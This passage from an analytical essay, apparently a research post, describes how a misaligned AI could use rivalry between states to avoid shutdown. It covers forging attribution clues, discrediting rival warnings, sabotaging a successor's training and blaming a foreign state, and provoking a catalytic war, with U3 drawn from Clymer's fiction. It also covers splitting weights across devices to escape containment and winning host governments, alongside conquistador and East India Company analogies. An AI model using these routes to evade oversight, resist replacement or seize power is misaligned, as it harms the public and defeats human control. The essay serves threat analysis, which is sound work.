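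The malware also contained a forged clue. Programs built with Microsoft's tools carry a hidden record of which versions of those tools were used, and the record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched the one in earlier North Korean malware. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the program referred to a component that did not exist when those versions were current. Somebody had copied the record from the older malware. Kaspersky published this finding about a month after the ceremony. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

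The forgery failed because its makers overlooked a detail, and a capable AI might make fewer such errors. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style, communication patterns and methods of operation. When investigators suspect a government, an intelligence service can look for confirmation by intercepting a hacking unit's messages or recruiting one of its officers. They would lack these sources if an AI worked alone, because it would have no colleagues to exchange messages with or to inform on it.

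The same logic would let states hide behind an AI. Once officials accept that AI systems sometimes escape and launch attacks, a guilty government can plant traces of one in its own attack and feign concern. Suppose that forgery raises the share of state attacks with such traces from 20 to 40 percent. The traces would then be only twice as likely in an attack by an AI as in one by a state, and finding them would raise the probability that an AI was responsible from 10 percent to just 18 percent. Evidence of a real rogue AI would persuade fewer people because some governments had faked such evidence.

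### Why a rival's warning sounds like a trick

The problem is worse if one government tries to warn the other before anything has happened. Suppose Chinese officials tell Washington that America's most capable model is misaligned and that its developer should shut it down. Doing so might prevent a disaster if the warning is true, but if it is false, the United States gives up its best system and China catches up. Each side would expect the other to see the advantage of giving a false warning.

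Suppose the Americans put the chance that their model is dangerous at 10 percent. They think China would warn them 90 percent of the time if it were dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, since a false warning is easy to give and a pause would help China. A warning is then only 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it raises the Americans' estimate to about 14 percent. They probably wouldn't pause.

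Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* imagines rivalry between companies in one country helping a misaligned AI avoid scrutiny. The AI, an American model called U3, has secretly taken over its developer's data centres. Models at other companies warn that the developer's lie detectors don't work, and one openly accuses U3 of being misaligned. Officials dismiss the warnings because companies that have fallen behind have a strong motive to call the leader reckless. A foreign adversary would have an even harder time being believed. Wildeford and Delaney argue that low trust between the United States and China makes even honest communication hard to recognise as honest.

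A warning becomes more credible if it comes with a sacrifice that a liar would be unwilling to make. China might offer, for example, to stop its own comparable project and let American inspectors watch while both countries examined the model. A government that feared a disaster might accept those terms, while one that only wanted to catch up would lose the advantage it was hoping for. If the Americans thought China would make such an offer 50 percent of the time when the danger was real and 5 percent of the time when it wasn't, the offer would raise their estimate of the probability that the danger was real from 10 percent to 53 percent.

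Giving away a secret can work in the same way. A rival that had stolen the model could test it without the developer's help. To explain the basis for its warning, it would have to admit the theft and perhaps reveal the spy or security flaw that made it possible. Intelligence services are reluctant to reveal such things, so the admission would show that the rival took the danger seriously, but not that the rival was right. The American officials reading the warning would also be learning of a serious theft, which could make them less willing to trust the rival.

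Rivals can avoid much of this distrust by sharing evidence that the other side can reproduce. The Chinese could hand over the exact tasks and settings with which the model had sabotaged its work. American engineers would run the tasks on their own copy of the model, in an isolated system in case the files contained malware. If their copy also sabotaged the work, the Chinese motive for sending the files would no longer matter much.

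The tasks would have to resemble ordinary work, though, because with enough attempts testers can get almost any model to behave badly in some contrived situation, and a hostile government would have the patience to try. A model might also recognise the test and behave well, so a failure to reproduce the result would not clear it. Officials might ask the accused model to help interpret the findings, as they might with any other difficult technical intelligence. Independent engineers whose judgement the officials already trusted would have to do that work instead.

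An AI that expected a warning about itself could discredit it in advance. It might forge several Chinese warnings about harmless models. American engineers would spend weeks examining each one and find nothing, and by the time a real warning arrived, they would have learned to ignore such warnings. This would be least effective against warnings that came with reproducible evidence, since the AI would have to invent failures that the engineers could reproduce. A secure line between the two governments for AI incidents could also help expose forgeries, because officials could at least confirm who had sent a message.

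### How expected sabotage could give an AI an alibi

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to attack a rival's data centres before it can build superintelligence alone, and they think this threat could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. Each state has less reason to try to dominate the world through AI because it knows its rivals would disable the attempt. The rivals could begin by secretly interfering with a model's training, then move on to open cyberattacks and later to missile strikes on data centres.

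In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics of MAIM by arguing that a race to superintelligence would tempt rivals into sabotage anyway, and that MAIM would make the results more predictable. States would discuss which projects they found intolerable, begin with mild measures and allow some inspection of their data centres. A project in which AI systems design their successors without human help would be an obvious target. They add that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the fear that sabotage will ruin a project can be enough to deter a government.

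Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the arrangement would be stable. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual, so it is unclear which step should provoke an attack. Sabotage might also fail, or lead to a war that the saboteur wanted even less than a rival's success. In a later analysis for IAPS, Delaney breaks the prediction into parts, starting with a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, Delaney estimates a 60 percent chance that China will respond with enough sabotage to delay American development by six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The chance of some sabotage is presumably higher, since the estimate excludes attacks that cause less delay.

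The next step is an inference that none of these writers proposes. If developers expect foreign sabotage, a misaligned AI can sabotage their work and let a foreign state take the blame. For example, a company's AI might learn that the company is training a successor with different goals, and quietly corrupt the training data so that the successor performs badly. If the engineers already knew that Chinese officials had threatened to interfere with such a project, they might blame China.

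Suppose investigators think there is a 20 percent chance each year that China sabotages a training run and a 2 percent chance that their own AI does. If a run is then ruined, they will put the chance that the AI was responsible at about 9 percent, leaving accidents aside. If they thought the chance of Chinese sabotage was only 1 percent, they would put the chance that the AI was responsible at 67 percent. A policy of mutual sabotage therefore makes the AI look innocent, even though it did the same thing in both cases.

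China could deny the sabotage, but it would also deny it if it were guilty. It might even prefer not to deny it, because a reputation for successful sabotage would make its threats more convincing. Training runs also sometimes fail for no obvious reason, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as cover for a saboteur. That cover would work just as well for an AI as for a foreign government. Iranian engineers had a similar problem with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at their Natanz nuclear site for more than a year. According to Baliga and colleagues, the engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic saboteurs until European researchers found the worm on computers elsewhere.

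Suspicion of a rival state does not fully protect the AI. A company that suspects foreign interference will search its logs, restrict access and check everyone who touched the data, and it may discover that its own AI was responsible. The AI is least likely to be caught if it already does much of the company's security work, as Agent-4 does at OpenBrain, because it can then help conduct the investigation. Inspections under a MAIM agreement might also clear the rival, but only if they covered its cyber operations as well as its data centres, and few governments would allow that.

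States could make it harder for the AI to hide by privately acknowledging their own sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can work without attribution, but they also want early attacks to warn a rival that it is going too far, and such a warning is useful only if the rival knows who sent it. If states acknowledged their attacks, an unacknowledged one would look more suspicious, and engineers would have more reason to examine their own systems. A state that only wanted to cause delay would still keep quiet, so the AI's sabotage could still be mistaken for a state's.

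If the victim retaliates against its rival for sabotage that the victim's own AI carried out, the rival will see an unprovoked attack and may respond. Both governments could then escalate through the series of measures that was supposed to keep them from fighting.

### Catalytic war

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this a catalytic war, after a chemical catalyst, which starts a reaction and is left unchanged. No catalytic nuclear war has happened. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that AI and cyber tools make such a war more plausible, because a third party no longer needs nuclear weapons to start one and only has to mislead people who have them.

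His real example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry exposed the story as fiction, and the dispute did not escalate. But the two countries were not in a crisis with each other, and neither had forces ready to strike.

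Johnson also describes worse hypothetical cases. In one, a non-state group attacks two rivals at once and makes each believe the other did it, which leads one of them to strike first. In another, someone floods social media during a tense period with fake satellite images of a country's mobile missile launchers on the move. In a third, hackers slip a fake video of generals planning an attack into a rival's AI-assisted intelligence system. Johnson thinks leaders would be most likely to act on such material when they had little time, expected the worst of each other and had already given commanders permission to launch. He acknowledges that officials might expose a forgery in time, or that the accused country might talk its rival out of attacking.

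In all of these cases people use AI as a tool, and it takes a further inference to conclude that a misaligned AI could do the same on its own. Clymer imagines this in a fictional scenario about a misaligned AI called U3. U3 leaves a trail of messages that convinces the CIA China will invade Taiwan in three months, and it persuades Chinese leaders that the United States is about to strike their AI supply chain. It then calls an American warship in the voice of a commander, gives valid authentication codes and orders an attack on a Chinese base, and the officer obeys. The president finds out afterwards, decides not to admit a mistake and gets Congress to authorise a war. Within two weeks, both countries have used up most of their long-range conventional missiles. U3 had hoped for a nuclear war as well, but officials in both countries grow suspicious about how the fighting began.

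U3 wants the war because it plans to release biological weapons and wants to face weaker armies afterwards. It has also built hidden bases around the world, so it can survive the loss of many data centres. Most systems in the range that matters for this scenario could not survive that loss. An AI that needs chips, electricity and people to repair them would risk destroying itself by starting a war. Years of mutual suspicion would suit it better, since the two governments would refuse to cooperate but its electricity supply would stay intact. A misaligned AI might still start a war if it misjudged how far an accusation would escalate the conflict, or if it expected its developer to delete it within days.

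Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, replies to the broader fear that AI will bring about a nuclear war. In a study at King's College London, language models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. Singer argues that no leader would give a machine that choice or follow its advice against their own judgement, because leaders have great confidence in that judgement. In Singer's view, they would hardly let an AI pick a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have authority to launch. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the power to order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI projects on which the Chinese military had invited bids found none that involved nuclear decisions.

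This is a good answer to stories in which a machine launches the attack, but in a catalytic war, leaders decide to fight because someone has deceived them. Singer grants much of what that requires. AI-generated images have already fooled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. New manoeuvring missiles could cut the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten, and leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first idea they hear. Keeping the decision in human hands lets people question the evidence only if they have enough time.

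Nuclear orders also get far more scrutiny than most military orders. Many officers can fire conventional weapons without asking a president, especially if they believe an enemy is about to fire at them. The officer in Clymer's story checks the codes, finds that they match and approves the strike.

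## Why no single company or state can then end the problem

All of these schemes fail if the developer turns the system off in time. At first the developer can do this alone, but as the system spreads, more people have to agree before it stops running. Suppose an American company discovers that its best model has been sabotaging safety research. The company's options depend on whether the only copies are on its own servers, whether competitors have similar models, whether a rival state has a copy, and whether governments openly host the system.

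### While the only copies are on the developer's servers

The company's engineers can stop the model, disconnect the data centre from the internet and secure the weights without anyone's permission. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure people would have to switch off to contain them. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre, and a developer can often carry them out alone. Class 1 measures restrict groups of data centres, networks or robots. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

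Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should use each class of measures only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measures would. A company can therefore turn off its own model on a suspicion, because it would lose only some revenue and research time if the alarm were false, but a government would want to be almost certain before it cut off a country's electricity. As the system spreads, stopping it takes more people, and they need better evidence.

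The developer can still waste its chance, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027* when it keeps using Agent-4 despite the evidence against it. If a model escapes, Gruetzemacher expects a short period when it depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet set up backups. The developer might then be able to end the incident with a few calls to cloud companies, but it would have to tell them what had happened.

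### When competing companies have similar models

Suppose three other American companies trained their models with similar methods. Those models may have the same fault, so turning off the first one would no longer end the danger. The competitors need to hear about the sabotage, but the company that found it has reasons to keep quiet. If disclosure would cost it $10 billion in lost customers and delays, and a failed cover-up would cost $40 billion, it can expect to save money by hiding the incident whenever it puts the chance of exposure below 25 percent. The competitors would use the information to fix their models, which would benefit the public but not the company.

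A law can change that calculation. If penalties raised the cost of a failed cover-up to $100 billion, the company would do better to disclose whenever the chance of exposure was above 10 percent. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should report.

Competitors also have reason to doubt a company that speaks up. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure the model met safety standards. Within hours, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report titled after a reader's wish that Google would crush both companies, quoted a commenter who thought the two companies wanted federal protection from Google, open-source models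 and China. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) had already asked in September what the companies stood to gain from their warnings.

A company may be frightened and also hope to hold its competitors back, so a selfish motive doesn't show that its warning is false. InfoQ points out that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. That makes a six-week delay better evidence of concern than a warning by itself, but outsiders can't tell how far the delay sets the company back, because they don't know when the model would otherwise have been ready.

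Companies could check each other's claims by testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, looking for alignment failures, false statements and ways to misuse the models. SQ Magazine reported that they published the results even though Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service.

In 2026 the two companies nearly agreed to a more formal arrangement for testing each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, the contract would have been legally binding, and neither company would have kept the other's data. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones. Ehsan reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test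 Each Other's AI* (2026) that the companies dropped the deal after it reached the contracts stage, and blames a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. That may be too pessimistic, since the 2025 tests were voluntary, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) shows that some cooperation continued. But even if the companies had signed the contract, it would not have covered a model that its developer used only internally, as OpenBrain uses Agent-4.

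A government can settle such disputes between companies in its own country by force of law. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

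The department sent this one company a letter requiring an export licence for the two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic disputed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), writing that the method exposed only routine defensive work and that weaker models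 could find the same software flaws.

Anthropic still trained a new filter, which government researchers tested. Anthropic says it blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

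Amazon and Anthropic could have argued about the report for months, but the government withdrew the models within hours and kept them from most customers for more than two weeks while the experts argued. The government may have been wrong about the danger, since having the power to overrule a company doesn't make it especially able to judge the company's models. The dispute was also about people misusing a model. Cutting off customers might not stop a misaligned model, which could keep working inside its developer's data centre.

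A government could use similar powers against all four companies in the example. It could demand their records, have engineers test every model for the same fault, and order them all to pause, so that none lost ground to another by obeying. It might hesitate if a foreign rival would carry on. Its authority also ends at its border. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that could find the same flaws as Fable 5, and a letter to Anthropic did not apply to it.

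### After a rival state has a copy

Suppose Chinese spies steal the misaligned model's weights, or the model sends them to a server in China. The model could then run in China even if the American company deleted every copy it owns and the US government closed every AI laboratory in the United States. Requiring an export licence would not help either, because the weights would already have left the country.

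Each government can now stop only the copies on its own territory. If each had an independent 98 percent chance of doing so, the chance that both would succeed would be 96 percent. But 98 percent is generous for two governments that distrust each other. Washington would have to admit that its most advanced model was dangerous and had been stolen, and Beijing would have to decide whether the Americans feared the model itself or only China having it.

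Even if Beijing agreed, Washington could not easily confirm that the model was gone, because the 80 terabytes of weights in Shulman's example would fit on four large hard drives. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 but keeps the weights, so a new official with different priorities could restart them. Both governments would also have a legitimate reason to keep a copy, since engineers could study it to learn how to recognise others.

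Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat permanently. If people lift containment before they have neutralised the system, they are roughly back where they started. An AI might split its weights among thousands of phones and home computers and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when governments appear to be relaxing their controls. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the AI would run very slowly across so many devices, but it would have information about why its first attempt had failed.

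Gruetzemacher concludes that no single nation could manage a major incident in which the system has become entrenched across borders without either getting other nations' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. The framework sets aside the geopolitics of containment. It assumes that somebody has the authority to order each of its escalating measures, but in this example nobody has that authority in both countries.

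### When governments openly host the system

Once several governments know about the system and could run it, containment depends on the least cautious of them. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Every state capable of hosting the system at scale has to refuse, because it can keep running if even one accepts.

The chance that every state refuses falls quickly as the number of capable states grows. If each of n states independently has a 0.98 probability of refusing, the probability that they all refuse is 0.98ⁿ.

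| Capable states | Each refuses with 95% probability | Each refuses with 98% probability | Each refuses with 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 60% | 82% | 99% |
| 35 | 17% | 49% | 97% |
| 190 | Below 0.01% | 2% | 83% |

If ten states could host the system and each were 98 percent likely to refuse, there would be a fairly good chance of containment. With 35 such states, it would be slightly more likely than not that at least one would accept. If all of the world's roughly 190 states could host the system, each would have to be about 99.9 percent likely to refuse for containment to be as likely as with ten.

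The system can also repeat its offer. If each state has a 98 percent chance of refusing throughout any given year, the chance that ten states all refuse for five years is only 36 percent. A state that firmly refused at first could accept after a change of government or a lost war.

At present, the rows for two and ten states apply to a system that needs a large data centre. The Carnegie Endowment's figures suggest that even some rich countries have no big concentration of AI chips. Falling costs could change this. If the system needs a $1 billion data centre now, and the cost of the computing power it needs halves every year, then after five years it would need a data centre costing about $31 million, which almost any government could afford.

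By then, the leading companies would have much better models, so the old system would have less to offer. A government might still want the old system if those companies withheld their newest models from that government. The system might also do harm that doesn't require the most capable model, such as helping to design a biological weapon.

The calculation also unrealistically assumes that each government decides independently. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of a calm world, in which each state has a 99.9 percent chance of refusing, and a 10 percent chance of a tense one, in which each has about an 81 percent chance. The average refusal rate is still 98 percent, but the chance that all ten states refuse rises from 82 to 90 percent, and the chance that all 190 refuse rises from 2 to 74 percent. States that are cautious for the same reasons tend to be cautious at the same time, which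 makes it less likely that any state becomes a host but more likely that many do if one does.

Refusals can also make acceptance more tempting, as in the game of chicken. If nine states have refused, the tenth knows it would have the AI's help to itself. Suppose each state would otherwise have a 98 percent chance of refusing. If this temptation lowers the tenth state's chance to 70 percent, the chance that all ten refuse drops from 82 to 58 percent.

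States will also differ in how likely they are to refuse. Nine might be certain to refuse while the tenth has an 80 percent chance of refusing. The average is again 98 percent, and the chance of containment is 80 percent, about the same as before. But the other states now know which state to target with diplomacy and threats.

A small host could keep a misaligned AI running without giving it much power. According to Gruetzemacher, an AI needs data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots to operate globally, but it can survive in one region with only some of these. The weakest-link calculation is therefore useful for judging whether anyone can end the problem, but it is a poor guide to how much damage the AI will do.

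### What one country could do alone

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do, at short notice and without other countries' help, about a rogue AI that is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It considers three measures that might work globally: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown, and AI programs that fight the rogue one.

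A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces a pulse that can burn out electronics. The strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Many data centres might survive, because a windowless, metal-clad building cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength. The power grid, which people would need to fight the AI, might not survive. The explosions would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

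An internet shutdown could start with the large networks that carry traffic between all the others. If these networks all withdrew the routes to their addresses, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control them all at once, and most are probably based outside the United States.

The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, would be an easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If they shut the servers down, most lookups would fail after about a day, once the copies stored elsewhere had expired. An AI could get around this by keeping its own list of numerical addresses.

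Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly enough. Networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would still carry some. None of these methods would delete the AI, and people would have to hunt for it without the internet.

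The AI programs are more speculative. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter/killer might have a decisive advantage because it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computers wherever it could. But the restrictions that kept the hunter/killer under control might also make it too weak to win, and without them it could become a second rogue AI. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's study, would use such programs mainly after containment, because they do not immediately cut off the data centres and networks that an AI depends on.

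Vermeer judges that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that countries would do better to plan a joint response before a crisis. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which Vermeer expects to work better when people know where the targets are. The study therefore has little bearing on an AI with one known host. In that case, the United States would have a definite target but would have to attack a foreign country to reach it. If the host had nuclear weapons, Washington might decide to leave the AI running.

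### An international shutdown that came too late

Agreement between governments may not be enough if it comes slowly. In an exercise in Washington that used the *AI 2027* scenario, the players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. After the AI unmistakably went rogue, the players agreed on an international shutdown that unplugged the servers. One player said it took them a few months to lock everything down. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed at the end that it would find a way to expand its power and outmanoeuvre everyone else.

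The shutdown had also removed every other AI that might have helped them find the escaped AI. Any government would face this trade-off, because an AI that can find it may also be untrustworthy, especially if the same company made both.

The exercise is weak evidence that a late shutdown would fail, because the players judged the final outcome without playing it out and assumed that a superintelligent system could do useful work on a handful of machines. The delay is more believable, since governments would have to agree on what had happened, find the data centres and send people to check them. If the AI had a 10 percent chance each week of setting up a copy that nobody would find, a shutdown that took one week would leave a 10 percent chance of a hidden copy, and one that took 12 weeks would leave a 72 percent chance.

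### Could people simply find the data centre?

An AI that needs a large data centre is much easier to deal with than the one in the Washington exercise. Such a site uses a lot of electricity, gives off heat and needs thousands of chips that somebody has to buy. The chips fail and become outdated, so a host that could not buy new ones would gradually lose the AI's services. Meanwhile, the other countries could use their far greater compute to build better models and repair the flaws that the AI exploited.

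Hidden copies would also be less of a threat if useful work requires a large site, because governments would need to watch only the few countries that have one. They could act as soon as a copy started running, without first finding every copy. The problem would remain, but it might be manageable for decades.

The argument is convincing for a weak host. A coalition could stop shipments of chips to a small country, cut its cables or destroy the data centre, and the host could do little in return. The argument is less convincing for an AI that has learned to work with less compute, because the site would be harder to spot and more countries could provide one. It is also weak if the host is a major power. American satellites could photograph a data centre in China every day, but China would still control its power supply.

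## Historical cases of outsiders among divided rivals

Governments acting together could cut off most of what a misaligned AI needs. History offers some evidence about whether they would. Outsiders have sometimes joined a quarrel between stronger powers and ended up ruling all of them, but bitter rivals have also sometimes united in time to stop a common enemy.

### Cortés and the enemies of the Aztecs

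Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. But the Aztecs took tribute from many cities that resented them. They had also fought the independent state of Tlaxcala for decades and cut off its supplies of salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans attacked the Spaniards, failed to destroy them, and then allied with them.

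Cortés then entered the capital, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. In the summer of 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, who fled at night with heavy losses. Tlaxcala could have killed the survivors, and Aztec envoys offered it peace, but its leaders sheltered the Spaniards. By the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, according to AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

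The historian Ross Hassig argues that the Spaniards mattered because their horses and guns could break an enemy formation, and their allies had enough men to exploit the gap. On this view, Tlaxcala was using the Spaniards in its own war against the Aztecs. Its leaders feared the Aztecs, whom they knew well, and a few hundred strangers did not seem likely to become their rulers. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala kept its own council and some privileges but became subject to the Spanish crown.

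Much of the evidence comes from the conquerors. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that their letters and memoirs recast the conquest as a just war. The conquerors also had reason to exaggerate their own part in it.

### What the conquistadors can show about AI

In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Like Carl Shulman, he used the conquistadors as a precedent. Besides Hernán Cortés in Mexico, he cited Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war, and captured its emperor. Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Kokotajlo argues that all three men had somewhat better technology, and that experience of earlier conquests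 had made them better at strategy and diplomacy. An AI with a similar advantage might not have to fight humanity, because it could advise one human faction against another and become the real ruler by the time its faction won.

Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which caused the civil war. Europeans also failed to conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso. Even if it had cut Native Americans' strength by 90 percent, he argued, a small force would still have beaten a region 1,000 times its size, instead of 10,000 times. He also cautioned that such conquests might need "times of chaos", but withdrew this caveat after reading three histories.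 In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

Another reader quoted a military historian who thought that Native American military technology was thousands of years behind the Old World's and that Portuguese warships were practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. If that is right, we can learn little from these cases about what a modest advantage can do.

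The timing in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's argument, because smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured their emperor and won over Tlaxcala. But the disease also killed huge numbers of his allies while more Spaniards kept arriving, which helps to explain why the allies became less and less able to hold the Spaniards to their promises. An AI might not have an epidemic to weaken its allies in this way.

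The essay also gives too little weight to failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cuba's governor had sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. He found no great empire there whose resentful subjects he could recruit, and only four of the men survived. The contrast with Cortés suggests that a small force needs local divisions to exploit, though hunger and shipwreck caused many of the deaths.

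### How the East India Company sold protection

The English East India Company, a trading company, came to rule most of India over about sixty years, partly by selling military services to Indian rulers. Its opportunity came when the Mughal empire broke up after 1707. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) describes a "market for protection" in which rich but militarily weak states paid stronger ones to defend them against worse predators. In the 1750s the main powers competing for this tribute in northern India were the Afghans and the Marathas, a confederacy from western India.

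At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 East India Company troops faced a Bengali army of about 50,000. The Company had arranged for Mir Jafar, one of the opposing commanders, to change sides. It won the battle and made him ruler of Bengal. In 1761 an Afghan-led coalition crushed the Marathas at Panipat, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to tax Bengal. The Company could now offer protection on a large scale.

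Between 1786 and 1792, Awadh, a wealthy state in northern India, paid the East India Company about 74 percent of its revenue for its defence. According to Roy, such tribute left the Company's dependencies unable to afford their own armies, and treaties limited how they could use any troops they had. Paying for protection therefore left these states needing it even more and made the Company stronger.

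The Company obtained most of what it needed inside India. Its soldiers were mainly Indians under a small number of European officers, and it raised 90 percent of its war finance locally. Its revenue rose from £3 million in 1764 to £13 million in 1818, while the revenue of the Peshwa, the head of the Maratha confederacy, fell from £4 million to £1.6 million. By 1808 the Company had a standing army of 153,000.

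From 1798 the East India Company demanded more from the Indian rulers it protected. Under a "subsidiary alliance", a ruler paid in money or land for Company troops stationed in his state. He also dismissed other Europeans from his service and let the Company control his foreign relations through an official called a Resident, who lived at his court. *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web?* (2019) lists the major treaties: Hyderabad in 1798, the Peshwa in 1802, and the Maratha rulers Sindhia and the Rajah of Nagpur in 1817 and 1818. Hyderabad had gained territory by helping the Company defeat the southern state of Mysore. In 1800 Hyderabad's ruler, the Nizam, gave that territory to the Company to pay for the troops protecting him.

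### Why India's rulers did not combine

In 1780 the Marathas, Hyderabad and Mysore were aligned against the British East India Company. The Company returned a disputed district to the Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, and made a separate peace with the Marathas in 1782. Soon afterwards a French commander, Bussy, wondered whether the three could unite again, but Rajmohan Gandhi's *Modern South India* reports that they were not interested. The Nizam had even lobbied the Mughal emperor against recognising Tipu Sultan as Mysore's ruler.

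*Myopia or strategic behavior?* (Oak and Swamy, 2012) concludes that Indian rulers who joined the East India Company were acting sensibly on what they knew, though historians have often called them short-sighted. The paper studies the negotiations before the war of 1790–92, in which Hyderabad and the Marathas helped the Company against Tipu Sultan of Mysore. In 1784 the British parliament had restricted the Company's freedom to start wars in India, which made its promises more believable. An earlier paper, *Commitment and Conquest* (Oak and Swamy, 2009), argues that Indian states could trust the Company's promises more than each other's. Without that trust, the Company's military strength might have driven them into a coalition against it.

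The Company's restraint did not last. *A Time of Trouble* (Wilkinson, 2023) describes how Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, gave up the older policy of preserving a balance of power and wanted the Company to be the final judge of Indian disputes. By 1818, its right to intervene in allied kingdoms was beyond debate. The rulers' trust had depended on a policy that a new governor-general could change. A misaligned AI could also benefit from temporary restraints. Agent-4's promise that its hosts could watch it and unplug it would attract more governments if it were true at first.

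India is a closer parallel to an AI selling its services than Mexico is. Cortés joined a war that ended in two years, and his allies never handed their defence over to him. Indian rulers bought a service from the East India Company that they could not easily produce themselves, paid in resources that strengthened the Company, and gradually lost the ability to end the arrangement. They kept their thrones, so their loss of independence was less obvious than a conquest would have been.

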